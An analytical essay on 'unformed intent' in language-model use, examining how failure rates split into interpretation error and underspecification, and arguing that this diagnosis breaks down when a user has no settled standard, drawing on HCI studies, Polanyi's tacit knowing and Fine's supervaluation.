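# When users do not yet know what they want from a language model: unformed intent and how it gets formed

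## Three ways a clear wish can fail to produce the right output

Unformed intent is the state of someone who asks for something and cares how it turns out, but has no settled standard for judging whether a result is right. People brought unformed wishes to architects and speechwriters long before computers. The state matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they return a finished-looking text within seconds, whether or not the person has worked out what the text should be. Engineers have a standard way of diagnosing a bad output, but they built it for users who know what they want and don't get it. That case has to come first, because the problem with unformed intent is clear only in comparison with a case where the diagnosis works.

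Suppose a woman types "Write a toast for my sister's wedding, under 150 words." She wants something plain and affectionate, with no jokes about old boyfriends, and she could read any toast and tell whether she would be willing to read it aloud. The acceptable set, A, contains every possible toast that would satisfy her by her own standard. What she typed is the specification, a term that also covers any examples, constraints or attached documents. A second set, S, contains every output that complies with the specification. It includes toasts with boyfriend jokes, toasts in rhyming couplets and toasts that never mention the groom, provided each is for a sister's wedding and under 150 words.

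The last factor is the model, which builds a text in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A given specification therefore produces a probability distribution over whole outputs, so the same request can produce a different toast each time.

Now run the request 100 times. (The counts are inventions, to keep the arithmetic easy.) Eight toasts exceed 150 words. Forty-six respect the limit but are not what she wanted. The other 46 are acceptable. If A lies wholly inside S, the failure rate splits cleanly in two:

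P(failure) = P(outside S) + P(inside S, outside A) = 0.08 + 0.46 = 0.54

The eight long toasts are interpretation errors, because the model produced something the specification rules out. The 46 disappointing ones come from underspecification, which means the specification allows outputs outside the acceptable set. This division assumes that A lies entirely within S. If she would happily read out a toast of 160 words, part of A lies outside S, and some of the long toasts were not failures. The first term must then be reduced to the probability of landing outside both sets.

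### Why sampling is not a third term

The three-part scheme that adds sampling variation to these two causes comes from Commonplace, an online knowledge base about AI agents whose informal working notes were public in 2026. A human directs the inquiry, and AI agents draft and maintain the text. Commonplace's *LLM interpretation errors* lists underspecification, interpretation error and "indeterminism" (different outputs from the same prompt on different runs), each with a remedy. The list is useful, but its layout suggests that there are three quantities to add up, when there are only two. Each of the 100 toasts falls in exactly one region: outside S, inside S but outside A, or inside A. Sampling variation is why run 12 lands in one region and run 13 in another. Commonplace's *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions* makes the same point when it describes indeterminism as the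 mechanism that brings out different readings of a request.

One can check this by removing the randomness. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) ran small Llama models with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text. They compared ten bare prompts with ten that named the task and listed the permitted labels. On a task of judging sentiment as positive or negative, the untuned Llama 3.1 model produced text containing the right label about 4% of the time under the bare prompts and 73% under the full ones. Even without randomness, the bare prompts often led the model to continue describing the film, because nothing in the request excluded that. When Pecher and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the label words, the benefit was less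 consistent, and on a news-sorting task all the models did worse with the full instructions, so gaps in the request evidently do not account for everything.

When sampling is switched on, its effect depends heavily on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten differently worded prompts and running each combination 100 times. Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for about 11% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, compared with 36% for the prompt and 41% for the choice of model. For the number of ideas, repeated runs accounted for 34% of the variance and the prompt for only 4%. These percentages describe variation in scores rather than rates of failure, since a toast can vary a great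 deal from run to run without ever leaving A.

### What each remedy can reach

The usual remedy for an interpretation error is to check the output and correct it. For the toast, a few lines of ordinary code can count the words without error, discard each overlong toast and request another. This only lowers her failure rate from 0.54 to 0.46/0.92, or one half, and the counter does not detect the boyfriend jokes.

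Many violations have no such exact test. Commonplace's *Interpretation errors are failures of the interpreter* gives the example of a summary that contains facts missing from the document. In such cases, one can combine several fallible checks, provided each flags bad outputs more often than good ones and their mistakes do not coincide. According to Commonplace, the amount of checking needed grows with 1/(t − f)², where t is the rate at which a check flags bad outputs and f is the rate at which it flags good ones. By that rule, checks that flag 55% of bad outputs and 45% of good ones require 36 times as much checking as those that flag 80% and 20%.

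The remedy for underspecification is to narrow the request. She adds "affectionate, no jokes about former boyfriends", and S shrinks towards A. If the addition works perfectly, only the eight overlong toasts remain as failures, but it rarely does. The best evidence on this comes from *What Prompts Don't Say*, in which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected twenty plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers, writing product descriptions) and then wrote prompts that stated only some of them.

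When the prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements, the models still met an unstated one almost without fail in 41.1% of cases. A gap in the specification does no harm if the model's defaults fall inside A, which is why the formula uses the probability of landing in the gap rather than its size. The defaults covered format requirements well (70.7%) but did poorly on conditional ones, such as giving a weather warning when the weather calls for one (22.9% for conditional requirements overall). Defaults also change without notice. Between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for it. A developer would have seen the failure rate rise without changing the prompt or their standard.

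Yang and colleagues also tested stating every requirement. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when nineteen were stated together, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted with one another, but accuracy also fell on many that had no visible conflict. Narrowing S therefore moves some failures from the second term of the sum to the first, because the unwanted output now violates a stated requirement and the model still produces it. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may well follow a longer list, but the trade-off seems likely to persist at some length.

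The remedy for unwanted variation is to control sampling, most simply by setting the temperature (the parameter that controls how freely the model departs from its most probable choices) to zero. Commonplace's *Execution indeterminism is a property of the sampling process* raises the central objection that the user then gets the same reading of the request every time, which may not be the one she wanted. Her failure rate of 0.54 becomes either 0 or 1, depending on whether that single toast fails. Haase and colleagues note that the output can still vary at temperature zero because of how graphics processors divide up and round their calculations.

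If she needs only one toast, she would do better to keep the variation and run the prompt several times. Three independent runs will produce at least one acceptable toast with probability 1 − 0.54³, or about 0.84, and she can pick it out. Yang and colleagues observe that ordinary users consider a prompt successful once it produces one satisfactory response. A company whose prompt serves thousands of strangers can't use this approach because it has nobody to choose among the outputs.

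A wrong diagnosis leads people to the wrong remedy. Commonplace's *LLM debugging starts with retry-versus-rewrite triage* recommends running the same input several times, then suspecting sampling if the failure comes and goes and the request if it recurs. This test gives the wrong answer for the toast. The unwanted toasts turn up in 46 runs out of 100, which looks intermittent, so the advice would be to retry, although her sentence allows them on every run. Commonplace acknowledges that the two causes can blend, and adds that a failure that appears or disappears when the temperature changes points back to the request. A more reliable test is to count the toasts that break something she wrote separately from the ones that comply but still disappoint her.

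These kinds of failure can't always be told apart, because S has a definite boundary only where the specification is precise, as with "under 150 words" but not "toast". Commonplace gives the example of a request to refactor a function for readability, which means rewriting working code so that people can follow it more easily. Renaming variables, splitting the function up or adding comments would all comply. But two careful readers could disagree about whether a rewrite that makes the code three times longer still complies, and they would then disagree about which kind of failure it was.

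### The study behind the scheme

Commonplace cites *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the three causes are independent, especially its rank correlation of −0.433 between performance and stability. The study's measurements are careful, but they do not show that the causes are independent.

Ma and colleagues took HumanEval, a standard set of small Python problems with automatic tests, and had a model rewrite each problem description in the voice of programmers with different moods and personalities, such as anxious, confident, tired or a cautious senior engineer. They made thirty rewordings of each problem at each of three strengths, 14,760 in all, and kept the function's name, types and required behaviour fixed. Fourteen code-writing models then attempted every version sixteen times at a low temperature. For each version, they computed the share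 of attempts that passed the tests, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each attempt. Stability is one minus the average gap between the score on the original wording and the scores on its rewordings, so a model that scores the same on every wording gets a 1.

Across the fourteen models, stability and the plain pass rate had a correlation of −0.433 (p = 0.122, 95% confidence interval −0.875 to 0.249). Fourteen models are too few to tell whether the relation is a strong trade-off or mildly positive, and failing to detect a relation is weak evidence that none exists. Individual results still suggest a trade-off. Qwen2.5-Coder-7b solved 82% of the problems with a stability of only 0.40, while Python-Code-13b solved 28% with a stability of 0.61. Part of the negative correlation may arise because a model that fails most problems under every wording has little room to vary.

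A larger sample would not make the inference valid, because performance and stability are traits of a model, and neither is underspecification or sampling variation. Even a correlation of exactly zero between them would not show how the causes of failure relate. Commonplace also treats the comparison across rewordings as a measure of underspecification, but Ma and colleagues designed the rewordings to mean the same thing. The tests were identical for every version, so A did not change, and S was not meant to change. If an anxious tone lowers the score on a fully specified problem, the cause is how the model handles the prompt, which is closer to interpretation error.

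Commonplace also cites the study as evidence that emotional wording systematically lowers performance. Ma and colleagues report only mild effects in some models, and these differ between model families. The study's design is still useful because it separates repeating a prompt from rewording it, and both are needed to tell chance from sensitivity to wording.

### Splitting uncertainty instead of failure

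Machine-learning researchers have an older habit of dividing a model's uncertainty by source, and Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, adapted it to prompts. Their example is the question "Who is the president of this country?" No amount of political knowledge makes it answerable, because the question leaves the country open. Their method first has a language model write several clarifications ("this country refers to the US", and so on), then gets an answer to each clarified question, then compares the answers. With X for the input, C for a clarification and Y for the answer, the split is

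H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The first term on the right, the mutual information, is the part of the spread that depends on which clarification one adds. Hou and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity in the input. The second term is the average spread that remains once the question is clear, which they attribute, with some reservations, to the model's lack of knowledge. For example, a question about "the president" might refer to either of two equally likely countries. If the model puts all its probability on a different name for each country, the total entropy is one bit, all in the first term. If it splits its probability evenly between the same two names whichever country is specified, the total is again one bit, but all in the second term. Rewriting the question would help in the first case, while the second requires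 supplying knowledge.

The method detects ambiguity fairly well. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that human annotators labeled as ambiguous or not, it scored 71.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while the rival methods scored about 55. Replacing the generated clarifications with human-written ones raised the score to 89.8, so the method's main weakness is generating the right clarifications.

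This scheme has two causes where Commonplace has three, because it does not count sampling as a cause. Hou and colleagues sample ten answers only to estimate the distribution. The bigger difference is that entropy measures spread, while the toast formula measures failure. A model that wrote the same toast every time, and overran 150 words, would have zero entropy but always fail. Conversely, the differences among 46 acceptable toasts can add to the entropy although none of them is a failure. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, criticizes the two-way split on other grounds. It argues that forcing every uncertainty into one of the two classes creates conflicts, and proposes research on "underspecification uncertainties" in their own right.

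### The set that has to be there first

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result. For "solve x³ − x = 0" the two are the same, because substituting a solution back into the equation verifies it. For most requests the two differ, and Stoica and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a system performs a task correctly if the task is not well specified.

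In each of these studies, the experimenters supplied the right answer in advance. Ma and colleagues used unit tests, and Pecher and colleagues used correct labels. Yang and colleagues wrote a list of requirements and left half of it out of the prompt. When Hou and colleagues tested whether clarifications help, they designated one answer as the one the user wanted. In the toast example, the woman supplies the answer herself. Counting 46 toasts as failures and 46 as successes assumes that she would have sorted them the same way before the first run as after the last. If nothing yet settles how she would sort them, counting cannot give us the 0.46 in the formula.

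## Four reasons a user leaves something unsaid

Some people who say "I can't tell you what I want" do have a standard. Suppose four people each give a language model a page of notes and type the same request: "Turn these notes about my grandmother's shop into a personal essay of about 800 words." None of them mentions tone, and each has a different reason.

The first reason is indifference. The user leaves a detail open because any reasonable choice would do. For example, a student who needs a competent essay for a course that she passes simply by handing one in would be fine with a wry, tender or matter-of-fact tone.

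The second, an accountant, thinks of the shop as a comic disaster and wants the essay to be funny. He didn't type that because he assumed the notes made it obvious. He has an unexpressed intent, a definite answer he has in mind but hasn't given.

The third user is an editor who has spent years choosing essays like this for a magazine. She can reject a draft as sentimental in the wrong way after one paragraph, and she would reject the same draft next month. She can't say what the wrong way is, and when she tries, her description also fits several essays she has published. She has a tacit standard, which she applies consistently but can't put into words.

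The fourth user is a man whose grandmother died in the spring. He would hate some of the essays the model could write, so he isn't indifferent. But he hasn't worked out whether the story of the shop is funny or sad, and which essays he would accept depends on what he concludes. His intent is unformed. A completion is any full standard he could still arrive at, and a wry essay could be exactly right under one completion but an insult to his grandmother under another.

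### What interface designers take for granted

The closest published scheme comes from Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, who classified interactive AI systems by the kind of intent that each design assumes. By "intent" they mean the condition that a user's desire or intention places on the result. They describe it along six lines, including how directly the user expresses it, who shapes it and how committed the user is. The one that matters most here is the "gap", which concerns the details that the user didn't specify. It has three values:

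- A detail is underconstrained if the user's conditions don't discriminate among the ways of settling it, so any reasonable choice satisfies them.
- It is underexpressed if the conditions do discriminate, because the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it.
- It is indeterminate if the conditions don't yet discriminate although the user isn't indifferent. Faced with alternatives, the user would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing condition in doing so.

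The first and third values draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people can commit to a goal before settling every detail of how to reach it.

Ram and colleagues searched eleven conferences and journals on human-computer interaction for papers published between January 2016 and August 2026. They narrowed 1,352 records to 198 systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. Two of them coded 50 of the papers independently and discussed their disagreements, and one person coded each of the other 148. They coded what each design assumes, because a paper describing a system doesn't reveal what its users had in mind. The results are therefore evidence about designers' assumptions and don't measure how common each condition is among users.

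When designers treat a detail as underconstrained, the software usually fills it in and lets the user change it. Sonora, which builds three-dimensional soundscapes from spoken commands, chooses the volume and position of a sound if the user doesn't. Other systems turn the open choices into sliders, or make a guess with a confidence level and revise it as evidence comes in.

When a detail is underexpressed, the software tries to recover an answer the user already has. It may propose an interpretation and treat any correction as a sign it guessed wrong. It may also ask narrowing questions, accept an example in place of a description, or offer a few options. For example, VIVID, a tool for teachers, generates four versions of a classroom dialogue, and the teacher picks the one that best matches the lesson they had planned.

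When the user has not yet decided on a detail, the software asks exploratory questions or offers candidates for the user to react to. StoryEnsemble generates invented users, problems and solutions from very little input, and uses each selection as input to the next stage. On ImaginationVellum's canvas, a designer arranges sketches and images without a fixed concept, and the designer's choices in one round feed into the next.

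VIVID and StoryEnsemble look similar on screen because both show options and ask for a choice. But VIVID's design makes sense only if the teacher already has an answer in mind and it is among the four dialogues, because the teacher can't add one that is missing. If the mourner chose among four essays in the same way, the software would record his choice as what he had wanted all along.

Ram and colleagues also find that systems tend to show users something and ask for a reaction, whichever gap the systems address. They object that designers fall back on recognition even for users who could simply state what they want. With this approach, the accountant would have to read several complete essays to convey the word "funny".

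Their most striking finding is that almost none of the 198 systems distinguish a desire from an intention. Following Bratman, Ram and colleagues define a desire as something a system may weigh against other things or set aside, and an intention as something it is expected to carry out. They could define these two levels of commitment but had no mechanisms to describe. If the mourner types "maybe make it funny?", the software treats this passing thought like the accountant's firm request and rules out every sad essay. Ram and colleagues suggest that a system might show a preview when a wish is likely but weakly held, and could go ahead when the wish is firm.

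Ram and colleagues' theory defines underconstrained details by indifference, but their discussion of the systems says that this gap arises when users leave something open "whether deliberately or without considering it". This weakens the category, because users who haven't considered a detail aren't necessarily indifferent to it. Someone who never thought about the volume of the birdsong may turn out not to care, or may hear it and find that they care a good deal. A default that the user can edit serves both kinds of user reasonably well, which may be why designers haven't needed to separate them.

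### Whether a tacit standard needs its own category

Ram and colleagues put the editor in the same category as the accountant. Their example is a parent who knows exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't state the criteria, and they classify this as underexpressed. They cite tacit knowledge under a different heading, to explain why people so often convey what they want through examples. The classification is consistent with their definitions, because the gap concerns whether the user's standard settles the detail. The editor's standard does settle it, and only a description of that standard is missing.

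The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". He distinguished attending to a whole from relying on its particulars in order to attend to the whole. We recognize a familiar face by relying on features we can't list, and any description we give would fit millions of other people. The British police of his day had witnesses assemble a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and so on, and even then the composite was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, but recognized the man in a film of him walking about. Similarly, the editor may be unable to judge an outline or a list of adjectives, yet able to judge a full page at once.

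Polanyi also described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. So a person can discriminate reliably while giving a false account of how they do it. If the editor says she dislikes adjectives, she may still reject the text after a model removes every one.

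This is the best argument for a fourth category. A direct question is enough for the accountant, who will answer it correctly, but the editor may give no answer or a misleading one. She needs a method that works from her verdicts. Ram and colleagues list both narrowing questions and examples as remedies for an underexpressed intent, but only the examples suit her.

In Polanyi's cases, an outside event showed whether the person's recognition was correct, because the shock either followed or didn't. Nothing comparable shows whether an essay has the right tone for her magazine, so her consistency is the main evidence that she has a standard at all. Without it, her "I know but can't say" would be hard to distinguish from the mourner's "I haven't decided."

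The toddler example shows how easily overlooked criteria mix with unformed ones. It comes from *Gensors* (Liu, Petridis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for setting up a camera to watch for something the user describes. In a first study, six designers made such sensors at home and had trouble telling the model their personal requirements. In a later study with 12 people, the tool also exposed criteria that users had overlooked. A parent may have a firm opinion about a toddler who unrolls the toilet paper, but none yet about one who draws on a sibling's face. If the parent accepts the new criterion immediately, it probably follows from what they already cared about. If they have to think about what they would want, they had not yet formed a standard on that point.

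Three categories are probably enough for classifying designs, since the question there is whether a standard exists. Someone deciding how to help a particular user needs four. It makes sense to infer a standard from the editor's verdicts, but inferring one from the mourner's first few reactions could accidentally commit him to one completion.

### Three tests

In the earlier *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, Kreminski and Chung (2024) gave three reasons why creative software gets its users' intent wrong: users express too little, fixate on one narrow approach, or are uncertain what they want. Kreminski and Chung noted that such software can't easily distinguish a user who has left a wish unsaid from one who is uncertain. The following tests help to distinguish them, though none is conclusive.

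One can start by showing the user two drafts and asking whether they would be happy with either. The drafts should differ sharply in tone and as little as possible otherwise. If both essays were mildly funny, the accountant might accept either and look indifferent. The user should also read both drafts before answering, because the mourner could easily say "either" without reading them and then recoil from one.

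Another test is to ask directly, "What tone do you want?" *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of a user who knows that they want a pet in the picture but hasn't yet arrived at "cat", and so can't answer the question "What type of pet?" The editor can't answer a question about tone either, but for a different reason, so silence doesn't show which of the two reasons applies. An answer isn't decisive either, and is worth checking against a few drafts. Kreminski and Chung observe that people who are asked what they want may report what they already had in mind, or may expand their idea of what they want to include an answer.

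One can distinguish the editor from the mourner by showing each of them ten drafts, recording which ones they accept, and repeating the test a week later with the drafts in a different order. The editor should make nearly the same choices both times, but the mourner may not, because each draft he reads can change what he thinks the essay is about.

| Condition | Would either of two very different drafts do? | Answer to a direct question | Verdicts after reordering |
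|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes | "Any tone is fine" | Accepts nearly all of them both times |
| Unexpressed intent | No | Correct and immediate | Stable |
| Tacit standard | No | None, or a misleading one | Stable, except in borderline cases |
| Unformed intent | No | None, or one made up on the spot | Often change |

Researchers use a similar check on people who rate texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were, then saw some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings were highly stable. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators, and 46 of 48 judgments of these pairs received the top score. Judgments of similarity may well be steadier than judgments of what one likes, so it wouldn't be fair to require the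 same stability for an essay.

The level to expect by chance depends on how fussy the user is. If someone accepts each draft with probability *a*, at random and independently on each occasion, the two verdicts on a draft agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

For someone who accepts half the drafts, the probability of a match by chance is 0.5, and the probability of at least nine matches out of ten is about 1%. For someone who accepts a fifth, these rise to 0.68 and about 12%. A person who rejects nearly everything therefore looks consistent even without any standard, so the test works best with drafts that the user accepts about half the time.

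Even people with a settled standard can be swayed by the order of options. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points to survey research in which respondents may favour whichever option comes first or last, so it helps to look at which verdicts changed. If the editor changes her mind, it will probably be about borderline drafts. A general preference for early options does not explain well why someone would accept the wry essays one week and the mournful ones the next.

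A harder problem is that the test may create the standard it is meant to detect. Suppose the mourner realizes at the fourth draft that the story is funny, and holds to that from then on. A week later, his verdicts will match those from the second half of the first session, even if he had no standard when he began. A shift in his verdicts partway through that session would be some evidence that he formed the standard there. A company with many users can get better evidence by randomizing which draft each person sees first. If people who start with a wry draft choose wry essays much more often than those who start with a mournful one, at least some of them probably had no settled preference, although a strong order effect could produce the same pattern.

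### Cases that don't fit neatly

A client who says "I'll know it when I see it" is predicting their own reaction. The editor has good grounds for that prediction because she has recognized good essays for years. The mourner can sincerely say the same and be wrong, or he can accept the ninth draft mainly because the first eight changed his mind. Besides reordering the drafts, one can test whether the client has a standard by asking a colleague who has watched twenty of the client's verdicts to predict the next five. If the colleague does well, the client is applying some standard, even if neither of them can state it. If the colleague does poorly, the result is less informative, because the colleague may just have missed the pattern.

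Some users who say "surprise me" are indifferent, but many would reject most surprises. They want something they wouldn't have thought of, within limits they haven't stated, and the first test shows this quickly. The reordering test works badly here because a draft that delighted the user one week can't surprise them again the next. A fairer version would use new drafts of the same kinds. Others say "surprise me" because they don't know what they want and hope that a surprise will help. Kreminski and Chung's storytelling tool, Patchwork, has an option for such moments. It asks users open-ended questions about the world they are inventing, and users can have the software answer instead. Kreminski and Chung recommend this option for people who "neither know nor care" about the answer, but someone who doesn't know and does care can use it too, and will then need a way to reject the answer.

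The mourner may be clear about length. If a family newsletter has room for 800 words, a draft of 1,200 is wrong whatever he decides about tone, and a word count will show this. He may also have an unexpressed wish that the essay leave out his uncle's debts, and be indifferent about the title. The four conditions therefore apply to particular details, and a single request can contain all of them. The details also depend on one another. He probably can't say which scene should open the essay until he knows whether it is funny, so it is too early for a helper to ask about the opening first.

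### Goals that hold still and intents that move

*IntentFlow* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a user's goal from their intents. It describes the goal as the high-level objective, such as writing a cover letter, which tends to be explicit and stable. Intents are the lower-level strategies, preferences and constraints that emerge or shift along the way, such as a polite tone or a short introduction. The paper's writing tool, also called IntentFlow, shows the two separately on screen. It extracts a goal and an editable list of intents from the user's request, then adds controls such as a slider for length and tags for tone.

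Twelve people each wrote two texts, one with IntentFlow and one with an ordinary chat interface that used the same language model, with 20 minutes for each. Afterwards they labeled each of their inputs as adding an intent, adjusting one, deleting one or correcting the system's misunderstanding of one. New intents were about as frequent with IntentFlow (3.75 per person) as with chat (4.42). Corrections fell from 4.33 with chat to 0.50 with IntentFlow, while adjustments rose from 1.17 to 4.50. Part of the rise in adjustments comes from the counting method, because the software automatically labeled each slider movement as an adjustment and the chat interface had no sliders. The counting method is less likely to explain the drop in corrections.

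The labels are useful because they separate two things that look alike in a chat log. A user who restates "keep it concise" is repeating an intent the system missed, while one who asks for a slightly less formal tone is changing their intent. But the adjustment label doesn't distinguish a user who is approximating a tacit standard from one whose standard is still forming.

The study can't show that goals are stable, because Kim and colleagues assigned them. Each participant wrote a social media post explaining a scientific idea and an email applying for a job as a well-known person's secretary. Other researchers allow for goals to change. *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) defines design intent as an evolving understanding that includes the high-level goals. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people using AlphaEvolve, an AI system for open-ended mathematical discovery, who had to refine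 the problem statement itself as they learned what the system did. The mourner could likewise discover that he would rather write a letter to his mother than an essay. The distinction between goals and intents is a reasonable guide for routine tasks with a known purpose, but it shouldn't be part of the definition of unformed intent.

### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier explanation of why chatbots bring this difficulty out. It starts from the design researcher Donald Norman's model of using a machine, in which a person sets a goal, forms an intention, chooses and carries out an action, and then perceives, interprets and evaluates the result. Designers of conventional software could mostly take the user's intention for granted, because a Bold button works the same way whatever the reason for pressing it. A language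 model takes over most of the steps between intention and result, so forming the intention becomes the user's main job.

Their "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between a user's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. It has three parts. The capability gap is the difficulty of working out how a task should be done, such as which details to keep when cutting two pages to one. The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting an intention into words that produce the right output. The editor faces this gap, and the accountant faces a mild form of it. The intentionality gap is closest to the mourner's situation. A user types only a goal ("Write a toast for Taylor") and skips the planning they would have done if writing it themselves. Their first real task is then to judge a finished text without the sense of purpose that planning would have given them.

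Subramonyam and colleagues recommend that users do more of this work before prompting, by imagining how they would carry out the task. They also suggest interfaces that ask for missing information, such as the intended audience. They acknowledge that this takes effort and that many people will settle for an adequate answer. Their argument is based on cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish how often the intentionality gap occurs or how much planning narrows it.

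It also groups together two kinds of user. Someone who dashes off a request for a retirement toast may have needed only a minute's thought to work out what to ask for, since they know that Taylor loves golf and hates speeches. The mourner could spend an hour imagining his essay and still not know whether it should be funny. Subramonyam and colleagues say that users who have given only a goal will struggle with the question "Can the LLM do better?" The person writing Taylor's toast can probably answer it after some thought, but the mourner has no basis yet for deciding what "better" would mean.

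## Why the three-part diagnosis breaks down without a settled standard

Engineers use underspecification, interpretation error and sampling variation to explain why an output went wrong. When the output is the mourner's essay, nobody can yet say whether it went wrong, including the mourner. The diagnosis then fails for a reason that takes three premises to state:

1. The three-part diagnosis divides up a deviation between an output and what the user intended.
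2. Such a deviation exists only if something settles which outputs are acceptable.
3. With an unformed intent, nothing settles that yet.

If all three hold, there is no total to divide among the causes.

The first premise is simply how Commonplace introduces its scheme, as three reasons why output "deviates from what the user intended". The second holds because a deviation has two ends. The formula that Abbaschian (2026) gives in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* makes both of them visible. M is the meaning a speaker sought to communicate, M̂ is the meaning the listener reconstructed, and a misunderstanding occurs when

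d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where d is a measure of distance and τ is the smallest difference that would change what the listener does or concludes. If there is no M, the formula has nothing to compare M̂ with. This premise asks for very little. The user needn't be able to state the standard, so the accountant and the editor both meet it.

Much formal work on intent assumes from the start that a settled intent exists. According to *Intent Signal Theory* (2026), the user holds a "source intent" before composing any prompt, and a good response preserves it. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) posits a correct mapping from every prompt to an intent, then tests whether a model responds alike to prompts that map to the same intent. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) deletes some details from an image caption and rewards an assistant for recovering them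 from a simulated user. The recovery can be scored exactly because the deleted details are known. Even *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which studies users who change course, gives the user a definite hidden state at every turn, and that state determines a target answer. These assumptions fit the accountant's case, and the experiments would be hard to run without them.

The third premise restates the definition of unformed intent, the condition that Ram and colleagues call indeterminate. Experiments on whether hidden preferences exist would have to establish how often people are in this condition. The conclusion goes beyond these sources, because neither Commonplace nor Ram and colleagues combine the premises. The worked example that follows is invented, as are the 100 toasts it builds on.

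### One request, three completions

Suppose another woman types the same sentence, "Write a toast for my sister's wedding, under 150 words", and gets the same 100 toasts, eight of them too long. She isn't indifferent, because she would be mortified to read out the wrong thing. But she and her sister have had a complicated few years, and she hasn't worked out what she wants to say.

She could settle what she wants in three ways, and for simplicity we assume that she keeps the 150-word limit in each. She may decide that the toast should be plain and affectionate, and then 46 of the 100 would do. She may decide to tease her sister, which is how the two of them have always talked, and then 20 would do. Six toasts are in both groups because they are warm and contain a gentle joke. Or she may realize that the toast has to mention the winter they spent nursing their father. None of the 100 would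 do then, because she didn't mention that winter in her request.

| Completion | Acceptable | Too long | Complies but unwanted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and affectionate | 46 | 8 | 46 | 54% |
| Teasing | 20 | 8 | 72 | 80% |
| About their father | 0 | 8 | 92 | 100% |

The top row repeats the figures for the woman who knew what she wanted. For this woman, 54% is one of three candidates, and nothing about her yet makes it the right one.

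More data wouldn't close the 46-point gap between the top row and the bottom row, because the gap doesn't come from sampling. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 would only reduce the standard error of an estimate of 54% from about five percentage points to half a point.

The "too long" column is the same in every row. Commonplace describes an interpretation error as one that a perfect interpreter with the same specification would not make. This test doesn't depend on the user's standard, so anyone can count the eight breaches without knowing what she wants.

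Variation between runs can also be measured without the set A. One can count how many of the toasts open with a childhood memory, measure the spread of their lengths, or calculate the entropy that Hou and colleagues used. But she lacks values for the last two columns, which are the underspecification term and the overall failure rate.

### What is true on every completion

Some statements about her 100 toasts are true whatever she decides. Logicians can find them with a method called supervaluation, which the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) developed for vague words such as "bald" in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. Suppose Herbert is a borderline case. The meaning of "bald" doesn't settle whether the word applies to him, but people could make the word more precise in several ways that all respect its present meaning. Fine proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible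 way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Fine was writing about language, so applying his method to wants extends it. A completion takes the place of a precise meaning, and it is admissible if it respects what she already cares about, such as not humiliating her sister. The statement "this toast is acceptable" is true of none of the 100 toasts, because the third completion rejects them all. It is false of 40, the eight long ones and 32 others, because every completion rejects them. It is neither true nor false of the remaining 60, each of which is acceptable on at least one completion.

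Labelling those 60 toasts "undecided" hides which of them could be acceptable together. Fine's main argument is against this sort of shortcut. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite, yet "the blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. One can't work out the status of the combined sentence from the labels on its parts. The same holds for the toasts. Forty of the undecided ones pass only if she wants plain affection, and 14 pass only if she wants to tease, so a toast from the first group and one from the second can't both be acceptable. Counting all 60 as possible successes would suggest that the failure rate might be as low as 40%, but the lowest rate that any completion gives is 54%.

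The method also explains why it seems that her failure rate must exist. Every completion gives her a failure rate, so the sentence "there is a number that is her failure rate" is true. But the number varies from one completion to another, so no sentence of the form "her failure rate is *n*" is true. Fine makes the same observation about baldness. Every precise version of the word sets some number of hairs at which one more hair makes a man no longer bald, but that number varies between versions.

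On each of the three completions, her request allows toasts that she would reject, so it is true that the request is underspecified. It is also true that at least 54% of the toasts fail. But the amount of underspecification is 46, 72 or 92 toasts, depending on the completion, so there is no definite total for an engineer to divide among causes.

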